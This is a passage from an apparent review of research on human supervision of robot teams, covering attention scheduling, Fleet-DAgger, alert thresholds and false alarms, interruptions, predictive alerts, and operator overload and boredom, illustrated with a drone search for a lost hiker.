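The researchers then looked for a better schedule. They sorted robots into five states, such as needing a destination or being ready to pick up an object, and always gave the lowest priority to robots that were making good progress. The other four states can be ranked in 24 ways. With a separate ranking for each of the eight minutes, there are 24⁸, or about 110 billion, possible schedules. The researchers searched these with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps, mixes and alters the best candidates, using a simulation built from the players' records.

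The best schedule found had players spend minutes two to five mainly on work that robots couldn't do alone, such as picking up objects, and less on adjusting their routes. It gave low priority to sending robots in during the last three minutes. The simulation predicted that players with eight robots would score nearly three points more by following this schedule.

To test this, 12 new players each managed eight robots in three ways. In the manual version, they chose robots themselves. The guided version highlighted recommended robots in orange but let players pick any of the eight. In the automatic version, players pressed "Next" and the software chose, though they could switch off its recommendation for a particular robot.

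The predicted gain didn't appear. Average scores were slightly higher in the manual and guided versions than in the automatic one, but not statistically significantly so. Random choices would have matched the schedule 30% of the time, while players' choices matched it about 50% of the time in the manual version, 60% in the guided version and over 95% in the automatic version.

The result was disappointing partly because players took 1.6 seconds longer to help a robot in the automatic version than in the manual one. They hadn't chosen the robot, so they sometimes had to work out what was happening to it. When the researchers put the longer times into the simulation, its predictions agreed with the observed results. They had already corrected the simulation once, because a computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive and cut the average visual search from 20 seconds to 15.

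Crandall and colleagues conclude that such models should guide operators rather than dictate to them. The players' opinions support this. Eight of the 12 liked the guided version best, and eight liked the automatic version least, although it lowered their reported workload. Several said that the highlights drew their attention to robots they might have missed. The scores are much weaker evidence. Twelve players are too few to rule out a useful gain from guidance, and the reported test appears to treat the 36 sessions as coming from 36 different people, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

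### The cost of switching

Switching to another robot takes time before useful work can begin. Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, describe the steps in a simulated search of a damaged building. An operator who spots a victim in a small camera picture selects that robot, finds it on the map by its colour or number, and matches landmarks to work out which way its camera is facing. Sometimes she has to drive the robot a short way to see which direction it moves.

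In the queue model, switching time adds to interaction time, since the supervisor can't help another robot while she works out what the new one is doing. If each switch in the hiker search takes 10 seconds, every visit lasts 40 seconds instead of 30. With six drones, her utilisation rises from 81% to 90%, the average wait rises from 43 seconds to 76, and the number of working drones falls from 4.0 to 3.4. A sensible supervisor would therefore deal with everything a drone needs before switching to another. If Drone 2 has a frozen camera and will need a new route in a minute, doing both jobs in one visit saves a switch.

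Lewis and colleagues also wanted to know whether switching robots hurts performance more when software picks the next robot. In their first experiment, 30 people searched for victims with six robots that could report their own failures. Some sessions had no alarms, some listed every failed robot, and some showed one failure at a time in order of arrival. People who saw the full list marked victims sooner than people who saw one failure at a time, even though all the failures were equally hard to repair and the order shouldn't have mattered. The number of victims found didn't differ.

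A second experiment used eight robots and failures of varying difficulty, so that shortest job first could make a difference. People using shortest job first repaired more robots than those using first come, first served, and about as many as those with the full list. They missed fewer victims than those with the full list, but more than those using first come, first served. In *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) took these results as a sign that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively. Lewis and colleagues later reanalysed both experiments and were more doubtful, because shortest job first should have beaten the full list but didn't.

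The researchers suspected that software was sending people to distant robots in unfamiliar surroundings, while people who chose for themselves picked robots nearby. So they measured the distance between each robot an operator selected and the one before. In the first experiment, the average was 22.7 units when software dictated the order of repairs and 23.1 when operators chose from the full list. The second experiment also found no significant difference. Distance therefore doesn't seem to explain the problem, although the measurements included every switch, not only those made for repairs. People may work more efficiently on a robot they have decided to help, but neither experiment tested this directly.

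### When requests crowd out the search

A queue of failed robots covers only part of the supervisor's work, and *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) tested how such a queue affects the rest. Forty-eight students each spent 15 minutes finding victims with six simulated robots, and repairing failures was officially a secondary task. Half saw the status of all six robots. The others saw one failure at a time, with the shortest repair first. Within each half, the system reported 90% of failures to some students and only 50% to others.

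Students made more repairs with the more reliable system, and more victims passed in front of the robots' cameras, but the students missed a larger share of those victims. The steady list of repairs probably took their attention away from the camera pictures. The effect was clearest among students who could see every robot's status, and those with the reliable version of that display also reported the highest workload.

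Records of the students' clicks fit this explanation. The researchers analysed them with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers a person's unobserved state from a sequence of actions. With the reliable full display, students tended to choose a failed robot from the list, drive it to safety, return it to automatic control and go back to the list. When the display reported only half of the failures, they used the cameras more often.

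Results for shortest job first were about the same at both levels of reliability, which Chien and colleagues see as evidence that the method is robust. But according to the click records, students given one failure at a time mostly selected robots through the cameras and made little use of the queue, so its reliability would have had little effect on their results. Each combination had only about 12 students, and several of the differences between individual groups fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

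In the hiker search, the schedule should therefore include time set aside for looking at camera pictures. Otherwise the supervisor could answer every request promptly and still miss the hiker.

### Ranking robots by uncertainty and risk

The rules so far apply only once a robot needs help, and they assume that helping it has no effect on later requests. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) drops both restrictions. Its robots share one control program that learns from the actions people take when they step in, so helping one robot can reduce requests from all the others. "DAgger" is short for dataset aggregation, a training method that keeps adding human corrections to the examples a robot learns from.

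At each time step, Fleet-DAgger gives every robot a priority score and sends any free supervisor to the highest-scoring robot that isn't already being helped. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free. Once a supervisor starts helping a robot, she stays with it for a minimum time, which stops the system from moving her back and forth between robots.

The version the researchers recommend considers three things in order:

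- **Failure.** Robots that can't continue, such as one that has fallen over, come first.
- **Uncertainty.** Next come robots in unfamiliar situations. The software trains several neural networks on different samples of the data and measures how much they disagree about the next action.
- **Risk.** Then come robots that are likely to fail soon, according to a separate network trained on past failures.

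As an exception, the system leaves failed robots idle at the start of training. The control program is still poor at that stage, so a restarted robot would probably fail again, and people's time is better spent demonstrating the task.

The researchers judge each method by its return on human effort:

return = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time).

M is the number of people, N is the number of robots, and the reward counts completed tasks. The 1 prevents division by zero when nobody helps.

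In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, this version completed more tasks than the alternatives and achieved up to 8.8 times their return on human effort. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robotic hand. In the cube task, though, it caused more failures than the alternatives, perhaps because restarting robots that couldn't yet do the task gave them more chances to drop the cube.

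The supervisors in those simulations were trained programs. When two people remotely supervised four real robot arms pushing blocks, the method still did best, but only by a small margin. This was partly because people often had several equally good pushes to choose from. The software learned from their varied choices and became uncertain in situations where the robot needed no help.

Fleet-DAgger also assumes that supervisors always know what every robot is doing and can switch between robots instantly. In the hiker example, a 10-second switch took away the equivalent of about two-thirds of a working drone, so assuming instant switching could matter a great deal. A scheduler that counted switching time would sometimes keep a supervisor with her current robot even when another had a slightly higher score. The simulations support learning from well-chosen interventions, but they don't show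 that one person could look after ten such robots.

In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) survey research on connected humanoid robots. They expect some factories to run hundreds at a single site, and warn that unsafe behaviour can spread through a fleet in the same way as useful skills. Under a system like Fleet-DAgger, a supervisor's hurried mistake with one robot could become part of the training for all of them.

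## Alerts, false alarms and missed events

The queue in the previous section contained only robots that needed help. In practice, software often selects which sensor readings to show the supervisor, and some of its alerts are wrong.

### From sensor reading to decision

Suppose Drone 2's thermal camera takes a picture of the hillside. Detection software scores the picture from 0 to 1 for how much its warmest patch looks like a person. The score is 0.62, above the alert threshold of 0.5, so the message "Drone 2: possible person" appears on the supervisor's screen with a small copy of the picture. She is planning a detour for Drone 4 and has to decide whether to finish that first. When she turns to the alert, she enlarges the picture and compares it with the map. Then she dismisses the alert, sends the drone lower for a closer look or calls the rescue team.

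The search can miss the hiker at any of these steps. A tree may block the camera, the score may fall just below the threshold, or the supervisor may be too busy to notice the message. She may also look at the picture and mistake the hiker for a rock.

Alerts about the robots themselves work the same way, often with a much simpler score. In the monitoring software described in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011), one score was the time since a robot last reported its state. By default, the software issued an alert after five seconds without a report, and users could change that threshold. These alerts proved useful because a missing report meant a hardware or software problem on the robot or the network.

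### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

Scores for pictures with and without a person overlap, since a hiker under a blanket may score low and a rock in the sun may score high. Any threshold therefore produces four outcomes, known in signal detection theory as hits (an alert for a real target), misses (no alert for a real target), false alarms (an alert with no target) and correct rejections (no alert and no target).

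If an engineer lowers the alert threshold, some misses become hits, but some correct rejections also become false alarms. Raising it does the reverse. The only way to reduce both misses and false alarms is to improve the detector so that its scores for events and non-events overlap less.

The theory measures this separation as d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of the two kinds of picture, in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width,

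d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A detector that catches 90% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of other pictures has a d′ of about 2.9. Moving its threshold changes both percentages but leaves d′ the same.

A detector that catches 90% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of empty images will produce mostly false alarms when targets are rare. If ten drones each take 100 images an hour and 1% of the images contain a target, the detector catches nine of the ten targets and raises about 50 false alarms from the 990 empty images. The supervisor gets about 59 alerts an hour, of which only about 15% are real. Checking them at 40 seconds each takes about 39 minutes of every hour.

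Most alerts are false because targets are rare. There are 99 empty images for every image with a target, so even a small error rate on the empty ones produces more false alerts than true ones. The next table shows how the same detector would perform at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Targets caught | Empty images flagged | Alerts an hour | Share that are real | Checking time an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
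| Lower | 95% | 10% | 108 | 9% | 72 min |
| As in the example | 90% | 5% | 58 | 15% | 39 min |
| Higher | 80% | 1.9% | 26 | 30% | 18 min |
| Highest | 70% | 0.8% | 15 | 46% | 10 min |

Lowering the threshold from the "higher" setting to the one in the example catches one more target an hour and adds about 31 false alarms an hour. Lowering it again catches one more target every two hours and adds about 50 false alarms an hour. Checking every alert would then take the supervisor 72 minutes an hour, so many alerts would go unchecked, and the extra target might well be among them.

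The best threshold depends on the cost of each error. An image that has probability p of containing a target is worth an alert if

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

If missing a target is as bad as 50 wasted checks, the software should flag any image with more than about a 2% chance of containing a target. A search team would probably consider missing a hiker far worse than 50 wasted checks, which would justify a very low threshold. But this calculation assumes that each false alarm does the same harm, and the harm rises steeply once the supervisor has no time left.

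### How people respond to wrong alerts

False alarms and misses also change how people use the alerts. Researchers separate compliance (acting on an alert) from reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alert). In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. A supervisor who relies less on the alerts starts checking camera pictures that the software hasn't flagged, which leaves less time for everything else.

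Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested this with pilots who flew a simulated drone between waypoints, looked for targets on the ground and watched four gauges for system failures. An automatic aid sounded an alert when it detected a failure. More misses reduced only reliance, but more false alarms seemed to reduce both reliance and compliance, according to the summary in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006).

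Eye tracking also suggests that false alarms affect more than compliance. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared pilots who had no aid, a perfect aid, or one of two aids that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. Pilots who got frequent false alarms looked more at the gauges and less at their other tasks. Compliance alone would not explain why they watched the gauges more closely between alerts. The statistical evidence was weak, partly because each pilot usually encountered only two or three errors of one kind.

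Dixon and colleagues therefore ran a more sensitive test with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 scored trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no aid, and the other three had an aid that announced failures in a synthetic voice. The two imperfect aids were each right in 48 trials and wrong in 32. The table shows how well each group detected failures and how students responded to the aid's alerts and misses.

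| Aid | Students' d′ | True alarms accepted | False alarms accepted | Aid's misses caught by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | – | – | – |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 96% | – | – |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 93% | 35% | – |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 100% | – | 95% |

Students whose aid gave false alarms detected failures less accurately than students with no aid. Those whose aid missed failures did not differ significantly from the group with no aid. Both groups with imperfect aids did worse on average in the joystick task than students without an aid. The false-alarm group tracked poorly even in trials with no alert and no failure, which suggests that they were watching the gauge because they no longer trusted that no alert meant no failure.

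Students still accepted 93% of true alarms from the aid that gave false ones. That doesn't fit the "cry wolf" story very well, in which false alarms teach people to ignore true ones. Their detection suffered mainly because they also accepted about a third of the false alarms, perhaps because reading the gauge was hard work. A hurried drone supervisor might similarly accept a warm rock as a person and send the rescue team to it.

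The experiment's conditions were also more favorable to the aid than those of a real search. Failures occurred in half the trials, so 56% of the alerts from the worse aid were real, compared with 15% in the drone example. Each group had only about eight students, and the experimenters told them in advance which kind of error to expect.

False alarms may not always be worse than misses. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that most of the studies used difficult detection tasks. An earlier experiment found that both errors damage trust about equally when people can easily see that the software is wrong. The consequences also differ, since a false alarm may delay a train but a miss may kill someone. Software can make both errors at once by missing a person and highlighting an empty patch nearby. In a fault detection task, this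 combination did more harm than the two errors added together.

The effect of false alarms and misses also depends on the person. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who rated themselves good at controlling their attention did worse with false alarms, because they stopped using the alerts. Those who rated themselves poor at it did worse with misses, because they relied on the alerts too much.

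Another cited experiment found that some alerts that need no action can increase trust. Suppose the software warns that Drone 5 is approaching a mast, and the supervisor sees that it is already turning away. She didn't need the alert, but it can increase her trust because she can see why the software raised it. She would see no such reason if a detector kept flagging bare ground.

### The 70% rule

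Wickens and Dixon also pooled earlier experiments to find out how reliable an aid has to be to be useful. Chen and colleagues report that the break-even point was about 70%, and that people with less reliable aids did worse than people with none. Designers can use this figure as a rough warning, but there are good reasons not to treat it as a pass mark.

The kind of error an alerting aid makes matters as well as the number. The two imperfect aids in the joystick experiment were both 60% reliable, but only the one prone to false alarms clearly made students worse at detecting failures. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) found the opposite pattern. An alerting system with four false alarms for every miss helped people, while systems prone to misses hurt their performance. So neither an aid's overall reliability nor a general rule about which error is worse is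 enough to predict whether the aid will help.

"Reliability" can also mislead when targets are rare. The detector in the drone example classifies about 95% of images correctly, but only 15% of its alerts are real. Software that never raised an alert would be 99% correct and miss every target. Buyers should ask how many alerts a detector will raise in an hour of real work and how many of those will be real.

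Nor does a good aid guarantee good results. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people judged whether a signal was present, with advice from an aid that had a d′ of 3, about the same as the drone detector. If a person and an aid make independent errors and combine their information perfectly, their joint d′ is

√(d′₁² + d′₂²).

A person with a d′ of 2 could therefore reach about 3.6 with this aid. The people in the experiment did much worse than they would have if they had combined their own judgements with the aid's perfectly. Their results were close to those of the least efficient models considered, and pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently. The main problem seems to have been that people didn't use the aid enough.

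Alerts can also help with one task while harming another. In the experiment by Chien and colleagues described earlier, students with a more reliable list of failed robots missed a larger share of the victims shown on camera.

### Tests with several robots

Accurate warnings seem to help people who supervise several robots. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) asked people, mostly students, to watch three or six simulated robots follow planned routes on a map. Every five seconds a robot began to drift off its route. Six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the supervisor had already redirected it. In half the sessions, a list of the robots showed an orange warning icon beside any that were drifting. In the others, people had to spot the drift on the map.

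The analysis covered 21 people. When supervising six robots, the typical person had two robots stop if the system gave no warnings and none if it did. Warnings cut the average time to correct a drifting robot by about two seconds with six robots and about one second with three. They also made the job feel less demanding.

Warnings had a much smaller effect on the final score. With six robots, they added about 170 points out of a possible 9,000. Robots still earned half points while drifting, and some corrected themselves, so slow responses lowered the score only slightly. Every warning was accurate, so these results are a best case for warnings.

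In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested whether shorter spoken alerts can leave time for more of them. Their 114 participants monitored six readings from each of four delivery drones. The screen showed these readings as changing numbers, without colours or highlights. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds, and three or four readings became critical during it. A briefing before each scene told participants about either most or only a few of the coming problems.

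For one group, a voice described problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. The other group's assistant estimated what the listener already knew, so it could shorten "drone 3, battery low" to "battery low" when the briefing had led the listener to expect trouble with drone 3. The full version takes 1.5 to 3 times as long to say.

The assistant uses a model of how people interpret incomplete messages:

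belief after the message ∝ chance of using that message for this drone × belief before it.

Suppose the assistant would be equally likely to say "battery low" whichever of the four drones it meant. A listener who was already 90% sure that Drone 3's battery would fail next remains 90% sure that the message is about Drone 3. A listener with no briefing can give each drone only a 25% chance, so the assistant should name the drone. The assistant weighs the listener's uncertainty against the speaking time saved by leaving out the name.

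Participants understood the short alerts almost as reliably as the full ones and responded sooner. They detected more problems overall and didn't report significantly more mental demand. The advantage was largest when people had heard about only a few of the problems, possibly because the assistant also chose which problems to mention and used its time on the ones they didn't know about. Simulations had predicted that well-briefed people would benefit most, because the assistant could leave out more.

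The assistant changed the wording, order and choice of alerts together, so the overall gain doesn't show how much each change helped. Its task was also unusually easy because the experimenters controlled what each person learned in the briefing. In the hiker search, software would have to guess what the supervisor had noticed and still remembered. If it guessed wrong, "battery low" could send her to the wrong drone.

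Alerts can also use touch. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated car or drone as up to three other vehicles closed in on it. Participants watched camera pictures, wore a vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard, or had both. They reported better awareness and no higher workload with the vest, even with the screens off, than with pictures alone.

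But each person supervised only one vehicle at a time. With six drones, a vibration on the left would also have to show which drone was in danger. Participants also rated their own awareness on the SART questionnaire, which can't detect hazards they never noticed.

### Grading and grouping alerts

A single threshold loses useful information, because an image that scores 0.51 produces the same alert as one that scores 0.99. Graded alerts would preserve that difference. In the drone example, the software could show a red alert for images above the "higher" threshold in the table and an amber one for the rest of the 58. Each hour, the supervisor would get about 26 red alerts, 30% of them real, and 32 amber alerts, one of them real. She could check the red alerts promptly, which would take 18 minutes an hour, and leave the amber ones for quiet moments.

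Experiments support graded alerts less strongly than the arithmetic suggests. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people used an aid inefficiently even though it gave an estimate of its certainty with each judgement. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* also did not settle whether graded alerts help. They might help more when a supervisor has several alerts waiting and must decide which to check first, but the experiment with certainty estimates tested only one judgement at a time.

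Grouping combines alerts that have the same cause. If each warm rock triggers alerts in three overlapping images, merging them cuts about 50 false alarms an hour to 17. However, a supervisor who dismisses a cluster of warm rocks may also dismiss a hiker among them. The software could also alert the supervisor only after detecting a target in at least two of three images. If the errors in the three images were independent, this would raise the hit rate from 90% to 97% and cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.7%. The real gain would be smaller, because a rock that looks like a person in one image will probably look like one in the next.

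Software can also hold back alerts about problems that a robot may solve by itself. In *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, when a robot lost sight of the target it was following, the system waited to send an alert until the robot was searching aimlessly and its chances of finding the target again were getting worse. In Bahodi and colleagues' experiment, waiting six seconds before each warning would have spared people some unnecessary work, but other robots would have stopped before the warning came.

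### When to interrupt

Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that interruptions do the most harm while a person is forming a plan or judging its outcome. They recommend interrupting only in an emergency or when workload is low, such as when the supervisor has finished evaluating one plan and hasn't started the next. If she is halfway through planning Drone 4's detour, an alert about a warm shape moving towards trees should interrupt her, but one about a smeared lens can wait until she has finished.

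The timing of a robot's interruptions seems to affect people's opinions of the robot and their willingness to respond more than their output. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, varied when and where a robot interrupted its human teammate and what it asked. People found the interrupting robot significantly less helpful, though their performance on another task fell only slightly. In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018), people ignored a robot less often when it timed its interruptions according to how busy they were, but they completed no more tasks.

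Both studies involved people working with one robot. A supervisor of six drones gets more interruptions and has more to remember when she returns to her work, so the disruption could be considerably greater. Ignoring a poorly timed request for help also leaves the robot waiting, which matters more in a search than in a laboratory task.

Eye tracking could help software judge where the supervisor's attention is. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), people used several simulated drones to protect a convoy, with decision support that adapted to where they were looking. In interviews, participants said the support helped them plan ahead instead of reacting to events. But most didn't attribute any difference between their two sessions to the support, so the interviews are weak evidence that it changed their performance.

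### Warning about problems before they happen

*An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that simulates the rest of the mission to find problems while the supervisor can still prevent them, whereas most alerts report something that has already gone wrong. The system is meant for disaster areas, where robots can communicate with the supervisor only near a few scattered beacons. By the time she hears that a robot has broken down, another may be waiting for it at a meeting point.

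The software turns each robot's instructions into a set of tasks and rules for moving between them. It starts from the latest reports and runs the mission forward many times, with random breakdowns and delays. It then counts how often an unwanted event occurs and raises an alert if that share crosses a threshold. Supervisors can request alerts for events such as these:

- two robots failing to meet at the agreed place and time;
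- a robot entering a dangerous area;
- too many robots exploring the same area;
- a robot switching back and forth between two tasks.

The conditions are written in a formal language that can express timing, such as "both robots reach the bridge between 15:00 and 15:10". In one simulated mission, the loss of one robot reduced another's chance of making its meeting by 0% to 41%, depending on where and when the first robot broke down. A supervisor would find it hard to work out this effect from a map while handling other robots.

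Rare problems need a very large number of random runs, so the researchers force the event that triggers them and then correct for its rarity:

P(problem) = P(trigger) × P(problem given the trigger).

Forcing the trigger works if the problem can't happen without it. Suppose a drone has a 0.2% chance of losing its radio link during a run, and 10% of runs with a lost link end in a collision. On average, only 1 in 5,000 random runs would include such a collision, but a few hundred runs with the link cut deliberately would include dozens.

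Al-Hussaini and colleagues tested this on a robot that kept trying to rescue a broken-down teammate because of a badly written instruction. In 20,000 random runs there were three cases, which gives an estimated probability of 0.00015. With 500 forced runs, the estimate was 0.00013. They claim that this reduces the number of runs by a factor of at least 100, but their figures imply a factor of 28 to 40. Three cases are too few to check the second estimate closely, although the two estimates clearly have the same order of magnitude.

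The software can give some warnings without running a simulation. For example, if a robot is 3 kilometres from a meeting point and can travel at no more than 10 metres a second, it needs at least five minutes to get there. If the meeting is in four minutes, the robot is certain to miss it, provided that the reported position and maximum speed are correct.

Predictive alerts still need a threshold, and lowering it produces more warnings about problems that never happen. Predictive alerts also make false alarms harder to recognise. If the software gives a 30% chance that two drones will fail to meet and they do meet, the supervisor can't tell whether the estimate was wrong or the less likely outcome didn't occur. Al-Hussaini and colleagues left tests on people and the choice of thresholds for later work.

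*Generating Alerts to Assist With Task Assignments in Human-Supervised Multi-Robot Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2020) continued this work, and *Assessing the Impact of Alerts on the Human Supervisor's Decision-Making Performance* (Al-Hussaini, Guan and colleagues, 2024) followed with a human study. Supervisors who had the system made better and faster decisions, had more successful missions, and needed little training to use it. People with more trust in automation performed better with the alerts, and agreeable and conscientious people benefited most. The system suggested tasks for the robots as well as warning about risks, so the warnings alone may not explain the improvement.

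## Overload, boredom and lost awareness

A supervisor may miss an alert because she has too much to do, or because she has had so little to do for the past two hours that she has stopped looking.

### What happens as demand rises

Overload usually worsens only some parts of a person's work. Wong and Seet list several ways people cope with it. Some carry on as before and let the results suffer. Some deliberately lower their standards, for example by taking the first plan that seems workable instead of comparing several. Others abandon tasks, ideally the least important ones, though under pressure they may drop important ones too. Lowering standards can work quite well. In an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, people under time pressure assigned missiles to targets inefficiently but still met their objectives.

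In the hiker search, the supervisor will probably drop checks on quiet drones first, looking mostly at the drones with open requests and less at the rest of the map. *The eyes and hearts of UAV pilots* (2022) cites an experiment by Coyne and Sibley that is consistent with this. Operators tracked targets and other vehicles on a map. At high task load they knew less about the situation, and this was related to spending less time looking at the map.

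Her knowledge of the other drones then goes out of date. In the queue model for six drones, an average of 193 seconds passes between her visits to the same drone. If the drone flies at 10 metres a second for 150 of those seconds, it can be 1.5 kilometres from where she last saw it. She can also lose track of smaller facts. Wong and Seet describe a rescue robotics competition in which a supervisor didn't realise that the robot's camera was pointing off to one side. The robot had more collisions, and the team wasted more than half of its run and found fewer victims.

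Interruptions also take extra time, because the supervisor has to recall what she was doing and check what has changed before she can resume. Suppose Drone 4's detour takes 40 seconds to plan, and after 30 seconds an alert arrives that takes 20 seconds to check. If she finishes the detour first, she completes it at 40 seconds and the alert at 60. If she switches at once and then needs 10 seconds before she can resume planning, she completes the alert at 50 seconds and the detour at 70. Switching completes the alert 10 seconds sooner but delays the detour by 30, so it makes sense only if the alert is urgent.

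The 10-second figure is invented, and the real delay probably depends on how much happened while she was away. A display that marks what has changed since she last looked at a drone should shorten the delay.

More robots make all of this harder. In experiments that Wong and Seet review, workload was significantly higher with four robots than with fewer in a transport task, and it rose significantly with eight robots in an inspection task. They expect workload to grow exponentially if the supervisor also has to coordinate the robots. The growth may not be exponential, but it could easily be steep, because six drones form 15 pairs that could get in each other's way, and 12 form 66.

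### How busy is too busy?

The evidence better supports a gradual decline in performance as utilisation rises than a sharp limit at 70%. The 70% limit, which reduced the hiker supervisor's team from six drones to four, is a popular rule of thumb.

In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2010), Donmez, Nehme and Cummings had 74 people supervise a mixed team of simulated unmanned vehicles and measured how long vehicles waited because their operators were slow to turn to them. These waits were longer when operators were busy for a large share of the time. A computer simulation of the job matched the results more closely, and made better predictions for other teams of vehicles, when it included this relationship.

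Donmez and colleagues' results suggest that a busy supervisor becomes slower to notice or respond. The queue model leaves this out, so real waits should grow faster with utilisation than it predicts.

In the queue model, the average wait rises smoothly, from 19 seconds at 60% utilisation to 78 seconds at 93%. Neither longer queues nor slower responses imply a sudden change at 70%. As a round number for the point where waits become troublesome, 70% is no more defensible than 65% or 80%, and the choice depends on how much harm a wait does.

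There are other reasons to treat the number as approximate. A slow operator spends longer on each job, so she has higher utilisation and leaves robots waiting longer even if being busy doesn't impair her performance. Comparing busy people with less busy ones therefore probably exaggerates the effect of being busy. An hourly average can also hide the busiest periods. A supervisor who is busy 100% of the time for 20 minutes and 55% for the next 40 averages 70%.

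Performance on some tasks can decline long before utilisation reaches 70%. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Christin Hart (2010) studied people who were busy only 11% of the time on average. The busier participants answered questions about the mission less accurately (a correlation of about −0.5). In an earlier experiment on the same simulator, the target was about 70% utilisation, which counted as moderate workload.

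So 70% is a sensible planning limit for average load. It leaves some slack for requests that arrive close together, but a supervisor at 65% may still not know what her robots are doing.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Long quiet periods bring the opposite problem. Psychologists call sustained alertness vigilance, and they have long known that people tend to get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them. Wohleber (2019) describes two competing explanations in *Vigilance and Automation*. Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control, and which real workplaces don't have to copy. Joel Warm and his colleagues argue that automation makes the decline more likely even with a good display, because it turns people from active controllers into monitors. Better displays could largely solve the problem if Hancock is right,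 but would only reduce it if Warm is right, because some of it comes from monitoring itself.

Hart tested what people do in such a job. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and the simulation released only one target an hour. Planning software prompted participants for a decision every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. Thirty-nine people took part, three at a time in a mock control room, but because of software failures only 30 produced usable data. They had phones, magazines, snacks and the internet, and could talk to each other. The best performer would receive a $250 gift card.

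The mission required 1.87% of the operators' time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours, but they were busy for an average of 11.4%, or 27 minutes. They created extra search tasks, revised plans that needed no revision and re-edited targets they had already labelled. The group with the most required work was no busier overall than the group with the least, which suggests that people look for something to do when a job gives them too little.

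Even so, they spent much of the session on other things. Hart scored the video recordings and found that participants focused on the mission 34% of the time, did something else while monitoring it 22% of the time and ignored it 44% of the time. One person slept for nearly half an hour. The share of time spent focused on the mission fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) appears to report the same experiment. It adds that people generally reacted faster to events generated by the system as the four hours went on, even though they were paying less attention. Practice could explain this.

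The best performers used quite different methods. The winner focused on the mission 75% of the time and hardly spoke. Mary Cummings, who supervised the research, told MIT News that she would like to clone this person for boring jobs. The runner-up, whose score was almost as good, spent about two hours in a heated political debate with another participant, but he looked back at his screen about once every 86 seconds and caught nearly everything that mattered. Mastracchio and colleagues report that four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time. Hart's figures show three, so the two analyses must have scored some people differently.

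Mastracchio and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. That seems right for this task, in which vehicles moved slowly and little could go wrong in 86 seconds. It would work poorly if a supervisor had only 15 seconds to veto a drone's action, because someone who glanced at the screen every 86 seconds would see only about one in six of those requests in time. The conclusion is also based on looking back at the people who did best. Another participant in the same debate worked on her laptop during the pauses and wasn't among the top performers.

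The experiment doesn't settle whether very low workload harms performance. The common assumption, known as the Yerkes–Dodson law, is that people perform best at moderate demand and worse when demand is lower or higher. Testing the effect of low demand requires groups with different workloads, but Hart's three groups made themselves equally busy. People who focused more on the mission tended to do better overall, though the link was weak and fell just short of statistical significance.

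An obvious remedy for boredom is to prompt operators regularly, though prompts also interrupt those who are already paying attention. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) tested this remedy in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Participants completed two four-hour sessions, one with alerts meant to bring back their attention and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted for long periods, but the researchers warn that alerts may not suit people who can stay focused by themselves.

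### Why more automation can reduce awareness

Automation usually lowers workload by removing decisions, but a supervisor learns a lot about her robots by making those decisions. If she has to approve each of Drone 4's detours, she looks at the drone, the obstacle and the map each time. If the drone chooses its own detours, she saves perhaps 20 seconds on each one. After five detours, though, the drone is somewhere she doesn't expect, with less battery than she assumes. Her workload stays low until the drone gets stuck, and then she has to find all of this out at once.

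Lost awareness is a likely reason the most automated software in the air-defence experiment didn't eliminate waiting. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) notes that management by exception should shorten queues and waits for instructions, but it didn't stop users from losing track of their aircraft.

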